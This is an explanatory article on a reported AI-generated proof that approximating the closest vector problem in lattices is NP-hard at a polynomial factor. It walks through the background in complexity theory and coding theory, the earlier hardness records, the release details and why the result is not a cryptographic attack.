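# OpenAI's Astra result on the closest vector problem and its meaning for lattice cryptography

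## What is the closest vector problem, and what does it mean that approximating it is hard?

A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space of any dimension. The closest vector problem is to find the lattice point nearest a given target, which may lie anywhere in the space. A person can do this by eye on graph paper, but in several hundred dimensions nobody has a fast method that works for every lattice and target, and there are good theoretical reasons to think that none exists. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August 2026, added to those reasons a proof by an internal version of the company's Astra model that even an approximately nearest point is hard to find.

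The security of some encryption schemes depends on the apparent difficulty of finding short or close vectors in high-dimensional lattices. Bennett (2022) writes in *The Complexity of the Shortest Vector Problem* that these schemes also appear to withstand attackers with quantum computers, which is one reason the US standards agency NIST has adopted several of them.

### One lattice, two bases

A lattice is the set of all points reached by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of given vectors, none of which is a combination of the others. These vectors are a basis of the lattice, and their number, usually written $n$, is its rank.

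The simplest example in the plane is the lattice of all points with whole-number coordinates, written $\mathbb{Z}^2$. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are a basis of it. The vectors (3, 2) and (2, 1) are also a basis. Twice the second minus the first is (1, 0), and twice the first minus three times the second is (0, 1), so this pair reaches every point that the first pair does. Not every pair of whole-number vectors is a basis of $\mathbb{Z}^2$. Regev (2004), in *Lattices in Computer Science*, gives the example of (1, 1) and (2, 0), which reach only the points whose coordinates add up to an even number. Those points form a sparser lattice.

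The same lattice can be described by different bases, and the choice of basis greatly affects computations with it. *Algorithms for the Closest and Shortest Vector Problems* (Galbraith, 2012) illustrates this with the target (−0.4, 0.4), whose nearest lattice point is (0, 0), at a distance of about 0.57. A natural method, analysed by the mathematician László Babai, writes the target as a combination of the basis vectors with fractional coefficients, then rounds each coefficient to the nearest whole number. In the basis (1, 0), (0, 1), the coefficients are −0.4 and 0.4. Both round to zero, so the method correctly returns (0, 0). In the basis (3, 2), (2, 1), the coefficients of the same target are 1.2 and −2. They round to 1 and −2, so the method returns (3, 2) − 2·(2, 1) = (−1, 0), which is about 0.72 from the target and therefore not the nearest point.

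Rounding returns the one lattice point inside the parallelogram that is centred on the target and has the two basis vectors as its sides. For any basis of $\mathbb{Z}^2$, this parallelogram has area 1. If the basis vectors are short and nearly at right angles, it is close to a square, and every point in it is near the target. If they are long and nearly parallel, it is long and thin, and the lattice point inside may be far from the target. For example, Regev mentions the basis (2005, 1) and (2006, 1) of $\mathbb{Z}^2$. Rounding in that basis takes the target (−0.4, 0.4) to the lattice point (1203, 1), more than 1,200 units away.

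Silverman (2006), in *An Introduction to the Theory of Lattices and Applications to Cryptography*, calls a basis "good" if its vectors are short and reasonably orthogonal. Hoffstein (2015), in *Introduction to Mathematical Cryptography*, gives a two-dimensional example in which rounding finds a lattice point 76 units from the target with a good basis but 3,308 units away with a bad one, and warns that this difficulty gets much worse as the dimension rises.

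An algorithm for the closest vector problem takes a basis as input, and that basis may be a bad one. The best-known fast method for improving a basis is the LLL algorithm, named after Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, but it produces only a moderately good basis. Galbraith proves that a more careful version of rounding, applied to an LLL basis of rank $n$, always returns a point less than $2^{n/2}$ times as far from the target as the nearest one. At rank 100, that factor is about $10^{15}$. The algorithm often does better in practice, but no one can guarantee this for every input. Gao (2026), in *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction*, cites an algorithm that always finds the exact nearest point, but its running time grows exponentially with the rank.

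### The approximation factor

Solving the closest vector problem (CVP) within an approximation factor $\gamma \ge 1$ means finding a lattice point whose distance from the target is at most $\gamma$ times the smallest possible distance. A factor of 1 requires an exact answer, and larger factors allow points farther away, up to $10^{15}$ times the smallest distance when $\gamma = 10^{15}$.

In Galbraith's example, the closest lattice point is (0, 0), at distance 0.57 from the target, and it is the only acceptable answer at factor 1. At factor 2, any lattice point within 1.13 of the target is acceptable, including the earlier wrong answer (−1, 0), at 0.72. The four points that qualify are the corners of the unit square that contains the target. At factor 3, the limit is 1.70 and ten points qualify.

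The factor may also depend on the rank. A factor of $\sqrt{n}$, for instance, is 10 at rank 100 and 100 at rank 10,000. Hardness theorems about lattices usually take this form, because complexity theorists want to know how large the factor can be while the problem stays hard as the rank grows.

A larger approximation factor makes the problem easier. Every answer that is acceptable at factor 2 is also acceptable at factor 3, so a fast algorithm for factor 2 also works for factor 3. It follows that a proof that no fast algorithm exists for factor 3 rules one out for factor 2 as well. A hardness theorem at a larger factor is therefore stronger, since it covers all the smaller factors too. It is easy to get this backwards. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026), a podcast episode, the host Deirdre Connolly supposed that raising the factor in the new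 theorem brought it closer to the original, exact problem. Peikert, a lattice cryptographer, corrected her, saying that it goes farther from the exact problem, to factors where one might have hoped for an easy solution.

The shortest vector problem (SVP) is related to CVP but has no target. The goal is to find the shortest nonzero vector in the lattice, which may not be in the basis. In Gao's example, the basis vectors (2, 1) and (3, 1) have lengths of about 2.2 and 3.2, while their difference (1, 0) has length 1. CVP with the target at the origin has a trivial answer, because the origin is itself a lattice point. SVP rules out that answer by requiring a nonzero vector. This makes it a separate problem, and theorems about one do not automatically carry over to the other.

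### The yes/no form: GapCVP

Complexity theory deals most easily with questions that have a yes or no answer. For approximate CVP the question takes a slightly odd form, with two thresholds. An input to GapCVP consists of a lattice basis, a target $t$ and a distance $r$. It comes with a promise that one of two things is true:

- YES: some lattice point lies within $r$ of the target.
- NO: every lattice point is farther than $\gamma r$ from the target.

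The algorithm must decide whether the distance from the target to the lattice is at most $r$ or greater than $\gamma r$. If the distance falls between these two values, the input violates the promise and either answer is accepted.

Three targets in the lattice $\mathbb{Z}^2$, with $r = 0.3$, show how this works:

| Target | Distance to the lattice | Factor 2 (NO above 0.6) | Factor 3 (NO above 0.9) |
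|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.22 | YES | YES |
| (−0.4, 0.4) | 0.57 | outside the promise | outside the promise |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | NO | outside the promise |

The last column also shows why a larger factor makes the problem easier. Every point of the plane is within 0.71 of its nearest point in $\mathbb{Z}^2$, so at factor 3, with this $r$, there are no NO cases and a program that always answers yes is never wrong.

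Anyone who can find approximately closest points can also solve GapCVP by finding such a point and answering yes if its distance from the target is at most $\gamma r$. In a YES case the point found must be within that distance, and in a NO case no lattice point is. So if GapCVP is hard, the search problem is hard too, which is why theorists state and prove their hardness results for the gap version.

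### P, NP, coNP and reductions

"Hard" has a technical meaning here. Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its running time is at most some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the yes/no problems that fast algorithms can solve. The class NP contains the yes/no problems whose yes answers have short proofs, called certificates, that a fast algorithm can check. The certificates don't have to be quick to find.

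The standard example is 3SAT. Its input is a logical formula made of clauses, each with three parts, where a part is a variable or the negation of a variable. Gao uses this one:

$$(x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_4 \lor x_5) \land (x_2 \lor x_3 \lor \lnot x_5)$$

The symbol ∨ stands for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Setting $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_5$ to true and the other two to false works, so this formula is satisfiable. Setting only $x_2$ and $x_5$ to true fails because the first clause is false, even though the other two are true. There are 32 possible choices for five variables and about $10^{90}$ for 300. Checking any single choice still takes almost no time, so a satisfying choice serves as the certificate that puts 3SAT in NP.

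GapCVP is in NP for a similar reason. If the target is near the lattice, a lattice point within $r$ of the target is a certificate that can be checked with a little arithmetic. A NO case is harder to certify, since it is far from clear what short evidence could show that none of the infinitely many lattice points is close. The class coNP contains the problems whose NO answers have short, quickly checked proofs. For 3SAT, nobody knows a type of short proof that works for every unsatisfiable formula.

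A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. If B has a fast algorithm, then so does A, because any instance of A can be translated into an instance of B and solved there. B is therefore at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. The Cook–Levin theorem established that 3SAT is NP-hard, so to prove that another problem is NP-hard, it is enough to find a reduction from 3SAT to it.

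A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, so proving a problem NP-hard rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if they do. NP-hardness also concerns only algorithms that must succeed on all inputs. As Gao notes, particular instances and special families of an NP-hard problem can still be easy. For example, the closest vector problem in $\mathbb{Z}^2$ is easy for any target. Even if P differs from NP, NP-hardness doesn't determine how slow the best algorithm must be, and its running time could be well above polynomial or well below exponential.

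Some reductions make random choices and produce a correct translation only with a certain probability, so they support a weaker conclusion. Miklós Ajtai gave a reduction of this kind for SVP in ordinary Euclidean distance in 1998, and Bennett still listed finding a deterministic one as a major open question in 2022. Wan (2026) gave a deterministic reduction in *NP-Hardness of SVP in Euclidean Space*, so older texts that call SVP NP-hard only "under randomised reductions" are out of date.

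The expectation that NP and coNP are different classes limits the approximation factors at which theorists can hope to prove GapCVP NP-hard. If an NP-hard problem had short proofs for its NO answers, every problem in NP would have them too, because every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP would equal coNP. Few theorists expect that. *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ and Binary Nearest Codeword* (Song, 2026) applies this argument to lattices. Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev had found short proofs for the NO cases of GapCVP once the factor reaches a constant times $\sqrt{n}$, so NP-hardness at that factor would make the two classes equal.

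### Why the reduction has to open a gap

A reduction that proves exact CVP is NP-hard has to turn each formula into a lattice, a target and a distance $r$, so that the target is within $r$ of the lattice if the formula is satisfiable and farther than $r$ if it is not. In the unsatisfiable case, the target can be farther than $r$ by any amount. To prove that approximating CVP within a factor $\gamma$ is NP-hard, the reduction has to make that target farther than $\gamma r$ from the lattice.

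A reduction to GapCVP must send satisfiable formulas to targets near the lattice and unsatisfiable formulas to targets far from it, with none in between. Theorists call the first requirement completeness and the second soundness. The gap must be large enough that an approximate answer still distinguishes the two cases. Suppose the approximation factor is 2, and a reduction sends satisfiable formulas to targets at distance $r$ from the lattice and unsatisfiable ones to targets at distance $1.5r$. An algorithm that solves CVP within a factor of 2 could return a lattice point at distance $1.9r$ from the target in either case, which would not show whether the formula is satisfiable. The returned distance is guaranteed to show this only if every unsatisfiable formula gives a target farther than $2r$ from the lattice.

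On Security Cryptography Whatever, Peikert described this as having to "polarize" the instance and stressed that whoever designs the reduction does not know which case a given formula belongs to. The same fast, mechanical translation has to produce the right outcome in either case.

Completeness is usually the easier half, because the designer only has to make a satisfying assignment correspond to a lattice point near the target. Soundness is harder, partly because an unsatisfiable formula can be nearly satisfiable. If it has a thousand clauses, for example, some assignment may satisfy 999 of them. If a simple translation made the squared distance to the target 1,000 for a satisfying assignment and added one for each broken clause, the near and far distances would be $\sqrt{1000}$ and $\sqrt{1001}$, a ratio of about 1.0005. That gap could be enough to prove that exact CVP is hard, but not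 that approximating it within a factor of 2 is hard. For that, the reduction has to make even a single broken clause at least double the distance.

Another difficulty is that the lattice contains infinitely many points, most of which don't correspond to any assignment of true and false. Soundness requires every lattice point to be far from the target when the formula is unsatisfiable, so the proof fails if even one of these extra points is close.

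### Codes

The new proof obtains its result for lattices from error-correcting codes, where there is a very similar problem with bits in place of whole numbers. A binary linear code is a set of equal-length words of zeros and ones, called codewords, in which the sum of any two codewords is also a codeword. Words are added position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. The Hamming distance between two words of the same length is the number of positions in which they differ.

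Suppose a code has four codewords: 00000, 11100, 00111 and 11011. The word 11110 arrives over a noisy line. It differs from the codewords in four, one, three and two places respectively, so the sender most likely transmitted 11100 and the line flipped one bit. The nearest codeword problem is to find, for a given linear code and word, the codeword at the smallest Hamming distance from that word. A long code can have too many codewords to compare one by one, since a basis of $k$ words generates $2^k$ of them. Approximation factors and gap versions work as they do for CVP, with Hamming distance in place of ordinary distance and the length of the code in place of the rank.

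Syndrome decoding is an equivalent form of the problem that describes the code by the equations its codewords satisfy. The example code has three: the first two bits have an even sum, the last two bits have an even sum, and so do the first, third and fourth. The received word 11110 satisfies the first equation but not the other two, and this record of which equations hold is its syndrome. Every codeword satisfies all three equations, so the failures come entirely from the error. The task is to find the error pattern with the fewest 1s that produces the same syndrome. In the example that pattern is 00010, and flipping the fourth bit of the received word gives the codeword 11100. Finding some pattern with the right syndrome is routine linear algebra, and the received word is always one such pattern, but finding the pattern with the fewest 1s is hard. Gao explains that the two problems are the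 same because the patterns with the right syndrome are exactly the differences between the received word and the codewords, so the smallest number of 1s in any such pattern equals the distance to the nearest codeword.

The new proof relies heavily on Reed–Solomon codes. The symbols in these codes come from a finite number system, often one with many more elements than just zero and one. Each codeword lists the values that a low-degree polynomial takes at a fixed set of points. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points, so when $d$ is small compared with the number of points, any two different codewords differ in almost every position.

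## What did OpenAI publish, and what exactly does the theorem state?

OpenAI released the theorem on 1 August 2026 as one of ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The release consisted of an announcement on the company's website, a 249-page collection of manuscripts with the same title, notes by an AI model on how the proofs came about, and a repository of proofs in Lean 4, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

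Four of the other nine results are tighter upper bounds on how densely equal spheres can be packed in high dimensions and on the size of error-correcting codes, and new lower bounds on the computation needed to find the permanent of a matrix and on multicolour Ramsey numbers. Three more are a non-sofic group, meaning one that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate; a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture about groups and their operator algebras; and counterexamples to two conjectures about graphs. The last two are a proof of Ehrhart's conjecture on the volume of certain convex bodies and a theorem about playing a two-player quantum game many times in parallel.

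According to the abstract of the notes, *How the Ideas Came Together*, the model that wrote them had read both the finished papers and the original chains of thought, the text a model produces while working on a problem. The notes are therefore a reconstruction. OpenAI published neither the chains of thought nor the prompts, and Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, regretted the absence of the prompts. The closest vector problem takes up four pages in Chapter 8 of the notes, which corresponds to Chapter 7 of the collection because the notes spend two chapters on the permanent.

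The Lean repository is public, and its licence lets anyone reuse it. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), an account of the release by the software company noze, describes an index file that lists twelve main statements, each with its name, its location and the axioms it depends on. Readers who want to know what the computer checked can start with those statements instead of the 249 pages. Three days after the release, The Quantum Insider's *OpenAI Says Next-Generation Model Solved 10 Major Open Problems in Quantum Complexity* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not yet released detailed proofs, although the article linked to the paper.

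### Credit and cost

OpenAI attributes the mathematical arguments entirely to Astra. People then turned them into manuscripts with the same model's help. The announcement is less clear about who formalised each argument in Lean. One passage credits the model, while another says the company's staff "helped". OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the results but argues that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it arose. The paper's abstract credits only "an internal OpenAI model", according to noze, while the repository's metadata names Astra and OpenAI's coding tool Codex and gives a running time of one week.

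The ten results are a selection from the problems OpenAI tried. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success, and had not spent much on any of them. Astra may not have been necessary for the lattice theorem. Mowshowitz also quotes Levent Alpoge, who had earlier disproved the Jacobian conjecture with Anthropic's model Fable. Alpoge reported that Fable had solved five of the ten problems, including the closest vector problem, within 24 hours from a generic prompt and without internet access.

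OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at "roughly $2,000 at Sol API rates". This is what a customer would have paid for the same number of tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies bill, on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI already sold. Willison understood the figure as less than $2,000 for each problem. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), noze and Mowshowitz took it as the total for all ten, or about $200 per result. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, an article mainly about missing citations in two of the other results, also called it the total. OpenAI's wording, "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems", better fits a single bill for all ten.

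There is no separate figure for the closest vector problem. On either reading, the $2,000 excludes the cost of training Astra, the human work on the manuscripts and, apparently, the failed attempts on other problems.

### The four hardness statements

Chapter 7 is called "$n^{1/400}$-Hardness of the Euclidean Closest Vector Problem". Its main theorem, which Song's *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector Within $n^{1/8-\epsilon}$* (2026) locates on page 184 of the collection, asserts that a certain reduction exists. A deterministic polynomial-time procedure turns every 3SAT formula $\varphi$ into a basis of a lattice $L$ of some rank $n$, a target $t$ and a distance $r$, such that

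- if $\varphi$ is satisfiable, $\operatorname{dist}(t, L) \le r$;
- if $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, $\operatorname{dist}(t, L) > n^{1/400}\, r$.

In other words, GapCVP with Euclidean distance is NP-hard at factor $n^{1/400}$. The basis has $n$ vectors with $n$ whole-number coordinates each, so $n$ is both the dimension of the space and the rank of the lattice. The distance $r$ is also a whole number. The most natural choice for $r$ is a square root, but that is often irrational, so the procedure could not write it out exactly. The proof therefore rounds it up, and the gap is large enough to allow for the rounding.

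The same construction proves three more statements. Weisstein, in *Closest Vector Problem*, an entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, lists them together with the main theorem:

| Problem | NP-hard at factor | Meaning of $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| CVP, Euclidean distance | $n^{1/400}$ | rank of the lattice |
| Nearest codeword, binary codes | $n^{1/200}$ | length of the code |
| Syndrome decoding, binary codes | $n^{1/200}$ | length of the code |
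| CVP, $\ell_p$ distance, for each fixed rational $p \ge 1$ | $n^{1/(200p)}$ | rank of the lattice |

The $\ell_p$ norm is a way of measuring length that depends on a number $p$. It raises the size of each coordinate to the power $p$, adds the results and takes the $p$-th root:

$$\|x\|_p = \left(|x_1|^p + |x_2|^p + \dots + |x_n|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

For $p = 2$ this is ordinary Euclidean length, and for $p = 1$ it is the distance a taxi covers on a grid of streets. The vector (3, 4) has length 7 for $p = 1$, 5 for $p = 2$ and about 4.5 for $p = 3$.

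The exponents in the table differ because the reduction first builds a syndrome decoding problem and then converts it into a lattice and a target. The distance between the target and the lattice, raised to the power $p$, equals the smallest number of 1s in any solution of the decoding problem. If unsatisfiable formulas force solutions to have more than 16 times as many 1s as satisfiable ones need, the distances differ by a factor of more than 16 for $p = 1$, more than 4 for $p = 2$, and more than 2 for $p = 4$. Likewise, the factor $n^{1/200}$ for codes becomes its $p$-th root for lattices, which is $n^{1/400}$ in the Euclidean case. The lattice's rank equals the code's length, so the conversion doesn't weaken the factor in any other way.

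### Deterministic, and without further assumptions

A deterministic reduction makes no random choices, so it always turns a given formula into the same lattice, and it always preserves the answer. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of the problems in the table would therefore give one for 3SAT, and P would equal NP.

*Polynomial-Factor Deterministic NP-Hardness for SVP* (2026), a paper that builds on OpenAI's reduction, uses Subhash Khot's work on the shortest vector problem (SVP) to illustrate the weaker conclusion that a randomised reduction gives. Khot showed that a fast algorithm for approximating SVP within any constant factor would put every problem in NP into RP. Problems in RP have fast algorithms that make random choices, never answer yes when the correct answer is no, and answer yes at least half the time when the correct answer is yes. Putting all of NP into RP would be startling,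 but it is a weaker result than P = NP.

OpenAI's construction calculates in a finite number system with $2^e$ elements, which requires a polynomial of degree $e$ that does not factor, the counterpart of a prime number. A common way to find one is to try polynomials at random. In this reduction, $e$ grows only with the logarithm of the formula's size, so the procedure can search the candidates systematically in polynomial time and doesn't need randomness for this step.

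"Without further assumptions" means that the NP-hardness itself does not rest on an unproved conjecture. Song notes that Dana Moshkovitz and Priyanka Mukhopadhyay had each already obtained a hardness factor with a fixed exponent, but only by assuming the Projection Games Conjecture, an unproved statement about how hard it is to approximate a particular kind of constraint puzzle. Henry Yuen, a theorist whose work on quantum games preceded another of the ten results, cited the absence of such a conjecture as a reason the lattice theorem mattered to him.

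Weisstein adds that the proof does not use the PCP theorem, the main tool in earlier proofs of this kind. This makes the route from 3SAT to lattices more direct, but it does not affect the strength of the conclusion, since the PCP theorem is itself proved.

As with every NP-hard problem, the further conclusion that no fast algorithm exists still depends on P and NP being different.

### How large is $n^{1/400}$?

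For any rank that a computer could handle, $n^{1/400}$ is barely more than 1:

| Rank $n$ | $n^{1/400}$ |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.035 |
| $10^{9}$ | 1.053 |
| $10^{80}$ | 1.58 |
| $2^{400} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{120}$ | 2 |
| $10^{400}$ | 10 |

At rank 1,000, an answer within this factor is at most 1.7 per cent farther from the target than the nearest lattice point. The factor reaches 2 only at rank $2^{400}$, a number with 121 digits. For codes, where the exponent is $1/200$, the factor reaches 2 at length $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$.

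Even the small values in the table are not facts about particular lattices, because NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows as inputs get longer and implies nothing about any single rank. The reduction doesn't even produce lattices of rank 1,000. Song measures a formula's size as $N$, the sum of 100, the formula's written length, its number of variables and its number of clauses. The resulting lattice has a rank of roughly $N^{401}$, so even the shortest formula yields a lattice of rank above $10^{800}$, too large for anyone to write down. OpenAI acknowledges in its notes that "the claim is polynomial-time computability, not practical efficiency."

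The exponent comes from the same numbers. The 400th root of $N^{401}$ is close to $N$, so the gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas is about as large as $N$. For the lattices that the reduction builds, the factor is at least 100, but it looks tiny as a function of the rank because the rank is enormous. A smaller lattice with the same gap would give a larger exponent, and within weeks Song had brought the exponent close to $1/2$.

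The key feature of the theorem is therefore its fixed exponent. A fixed positive power of $n$, however small, eventually exceeds every constant and every power of $\log n$, though $n may have to be very large. For example, $n^{1/400}$ stays below the base-2 logarithm of $n$ until $n$ has nearly 1,500 digits. The previous record, which had stood for more than twenty years, had an exponent that shrinks towards zero as the rank grows. On Security Cryptography Whatever, Peikert called that factor "not quite a polynomial". Complexity theorists care about the difference because it determines whether hardness persists at polynomial factors at all. The value of the first exponent matters much less to them.

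### Is it a result in cryptography?

The reduction in Chapter 7 translates logical formulas into lattice problems but doesn't help solve those lattice problems. The chapter contains no algorithm for finding close lattice points, no attack on a cryptosystem and no theorem about any scheme in use.

OpenAI's announcement called the closest vector problem "a foundational lattice question related to post-quantum cryptography" (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers). This describes the problem accurately, since lattice-based schemes depend on the difficulty of problems in this family. The company went a little further by listing "lattice cryptography" among the fields its ten results span, since the theorem belongs to computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are.

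Press accounts followed OpenAI in linking the result to cryptography. SiliconANGLE wrote that it "bears on lattice cryptography", and The Quantum Insider counted it among advances with implications for post-quantum cryptography. Neither reported an attack, and The Quantum Insider correctly described the theorem as a stronger hardness result. Still, a reader who sees an AI "advance" mentioned next to encryption could easily think the model had weakened it. The timing made this more likely because, as Willison pointed out, Anthropic had announced only days earlier that its Claude models had discovered cryptographic weaknesses.

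OpenAI's theorem adds to the evidence that lattice problems are hard. But that evidence concerns lattices of rank above $10^{800}$ that the reduction builds from formulas. Deployed encryption schemes generate their lattices at random and use far smaller ranks.

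## What was known before, and why had the record stood for over twenty years?

Between 1981 and 2003, theorists proved that the closest vector problem is NP-hard to solve exactly, then to approximate within any constant factor, and then within a factor that grows slightly more slowly than a fixed power of the rank. The last of these results first appeared in 1998, and nobody improved on it until August 2026.

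### From exact answers to almost-polynomial factors

Peter van Emde Boas proved in 1981 that exact CVP is NP-hard. Berlekamp, McEliece and van Tilborg had proved syndrome decoding NP-complete three years earlier, as Weisstein records.

A short textbook reduction from the subset-sum problem shows why exact CVP is hard. Subset sum asks whether some of the whole numbers $a_1, \dots, a_k$ add up to a given number $s$. Let the $i$-th basis vector have $3a_i$ in its first coordinate, 2 in a coordinate of its own and zeros elsewhere, and let the target be $(3s, 1, \dots, 1)$. A lattice point that uses the $i$-th vector $x_i$ times differs from the target by $2x_i - 1$ in that vector's own coordinate. This number is odd, so its size is at least 1, and exactly 1 only if $x_i$ is 0 or 1. The distance from the target to the lattice is therefore $\sqrt{k}$ if some subset adds up to $s$, and at least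 $\sqrt{k+8}$ if none does.

With the numbers 3, 5 and 8, the sum 11 is possible and gives a distance of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$. The sum 10 is impossible, and the nearest lattice point, which uses the 5 twice, is $\sqrt{11} \approx 3.3$ away. But with a thousand numbers the two distances may differ by only 0.4 per cent, so the reduction does not prove that approximation within a factor of 2 is hard.

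In work published in final form in 1997, Sanjeev Arora, László Babai, Jacques Stern and Elizabeth Sweedyk proved that CVP and the nearest codeword problem are NP-hard to approximate within every constant factor. They also proved hardness for factors that grow with $n$, but only by assuming that some problems in NP have no quasi-polynomial algorithm (one whose running time is $n$ raised to a power of $\log n$), which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Later accounts disagree about the size of that growing factor. Mukhopadhyay (2019), in *The Projection Games Conjecture and the Hardness of Approximation of SSAT*, gives it as $2^{(\log n)^{1/2-\epsilon}}$. Song gives $2^{(\log n)^{1-\epsilon}}$ and adds that Arora's thesis records this larger factor for codes.

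Dinur, Kindler and colleagues (2003), in *Approximating CVP to within almost-polynomial factors is NP-hard*, removed the extra assumption and raised the factor to $n^{a/\log\log n}$ for some constant $a > 0$. OpenAI's theorem broke this record. Mukhopadhyay proved a factor of the same form for the nearest codeword problem in 2019.

OpenAI's proof does not use the PCP theorem, and neither did an earlier proof for nearest codeword by Bhattiprolu, Guruswami and Ren (2025), in *PCP-free APX-Hardness of Nearest Codeword and Minimum Distance*. The earlier proof reproduced the two bounds of the 1990s but did not raise the factor.

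### Why $n^{a/\log\log n}$ is not a fixed power of $n$

The exponent $a/\log\log n$ shrinks towards zero, though extremely slowly. With $a = 1$ and base-2 logarithms, the old and new factors compare as follows:

| Rank $n$ | $1/\log\log n$ | $n^{1/\log\log n}$ | $n^{1/400}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ | 1/4 | 16 | 1.03 |
| $2^{256} \approx 10^{77}$ | 1/8 | $2^{32} \approx 4.3$ billion | 1.56 |
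| $2^{65{,}536}$ | 1/16 | $2^{4{,}096}$ | about $2^{164}$ |
| $2^{2^{400}}$ | 1/400 | $2^{2^{400}/400}$ | $2^{2^{400}/400}$ |

The new factor overtakes the old one only when $\log\log n$ exceeds 400, or when the rank $n$ exceeds $2^{2^{400}}$. The number of digits in $2^{2^{400}}$ is itself a 120-digit number, so in this illustration the old factor is far larger at every rank anyone could write down.

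The crossover depends heavily on the choice $a = 1$, though. Dinur and colleagues proved only that some positive constant works. In general the crossover comes at rank $2^{2^{400a}}$, so if $a$ were 1/100, the new factor would be larger above rank 65,536.

No choice of $a$ lets the old theorem establish hardness at $n^c$ for a fixed $c > 0$, because the exponent $a/\log\log n$ eventually drops below any such $c$. *Complexity of Robust Orbit Problems for Torus Actions and the abc-conjecture* (2024) still listed hardness at polynomial factors as a major open problem.

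### Probabilistically checkable proofs

The subset-sum reduction produces almost no gap because an unsolvable instance can come very close to having a solution. Probabilistically checkable proofs, or PCPs, remove these near misses before the problem is turned into a lattice problem. A PCP is a proof that a checker can test by reading a few symbols at randomly chosen places. A true statement has a proof that always passes, while any attempted proof of a false statement passes with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the soundness error. The PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s, shows that every problem in NP has such proofs.

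*Mathematics of computation through the lens of linear equations and lattices* (Safra, 2022) describes PCPs as a way of characterising NP by gap problems. The gap problem comes from listing every check the checker might make, each of which is a constraint on a few symbols. If the statement is true, some choice of symbols satisfies all the constraints, and if it is false, no choice satisfies more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them.

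Moshkovitz (2015) explains in *The Projection Games Conjecture and the NP-Hardness of ln n-Approximating Set-Cover* that most hardness proofs of this kind start from a version called Label Cover. Its input is a graph whose edges run between a left side and a right side. Every vertex needs a label from a finite alphabet, and each edge has a rule that maps the left vertex's label to the one label allowed for the right vertex.

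A 3SAT formula translates easily into this form. The clauses go on the left and the variables on the right, with an edge from each clause to each of its three variables. A clause's label is one of the seven assignments to its variables that make it true, and a variable's label is true or false. An edge is satisfied if its two labels agree on the variable's value. If the formula is satisfiable, some labeling satisfies every edge. If it is unsatisfiable, some labeling may still satisfy all but one edge, so this translation alone creates almost no gap between the two cases. The PCP theorem gives a more elaborate translation, in which no labeling for an unsatisfiable formula satisfies more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the edges.

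Arora and his co-authors reduced Label Cover to CVP. In Moshkovitz's version of the reduction, the rank of the lattice is the number of pairs of a vertex and a possible label, and the gap between the far and near distances, measured as a ratio, grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the soundness error. Getting a large gap in a small lattice therefore requires both a small soundness error and a small alphabet of labels.

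Lattices bring a further complication, because a lattice point can use several labels at once, with whole-number weights that may be negative. Dinur and colleagues handled this with a problem called Super-SAT, or SSAT. Each constraint, called a test, has a list of satisfying assignments, and a "super-assignment" gives each entry a weight. If two tests share a variable, then for each value of that variable, the entries that assign it that value must have the same total weight in both tests.

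Negative weights allow a combination of permitted assignments to imitate a forbidden one. Suppose a test allows $(x, y)$ to be $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(1,1)$ but forbids $(1,0)$. Give the three allowed assignments weights $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$. The weights for $x = 0$ cancel, as do those for $y = 1$, which leaves $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. In every other test, this combination is indistinguishable from the forbidden assignment. The sizes of its weights add up to 3, whereas an ordinary assignment has a single weight of 1. But if only a few tests out of thousands need such a combination, the average total size per test barely rises above 1. Dinur and colleagues proved it NP-hard to distinguish instances with an ordinary solution, whose average is 1, from those where every admissible solution has an average above $n^{a/\log\log n}$, and a further reduction gave the same factor for CVP. They conjectured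 that the problem is still NP-hard when this factor is replaced by some fixed power $n^c$.

### Why the route stalled

The standard way to reduce the soundness error is parallel repetition, in which the checker asks $k$ questions at once. The error falls exponentially with $k$, so the gap grows to about $2^{ck}$ for some constant $c$. But the instance also grows, from size $n$ to about $N = n^k$. Parallel repetition therefore can't produce a gap of $N^\delta$ for any fixed $\delta > 0$, because $N^\delta = 2^{\delta k \log n}$, which is larger than $2^{ck}$ for large $n$, whatever the value of $k$.

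If $k$ is a high power of $\log n$, the gap is $2^{(\log N)^{1-\epsilon}}$, but the instance is too large to write down in polynomial time. *Approximation of non-boolean 2CSP* (2015) gives the exact trade-off. With an alphabet of $R$ labels, the gap is a fixed power of $R$ and the reduction takes time $n^{O(\log R)}$. Hardness results based on repetition therefore needed the assumption about quasi-polynomial algorithms.

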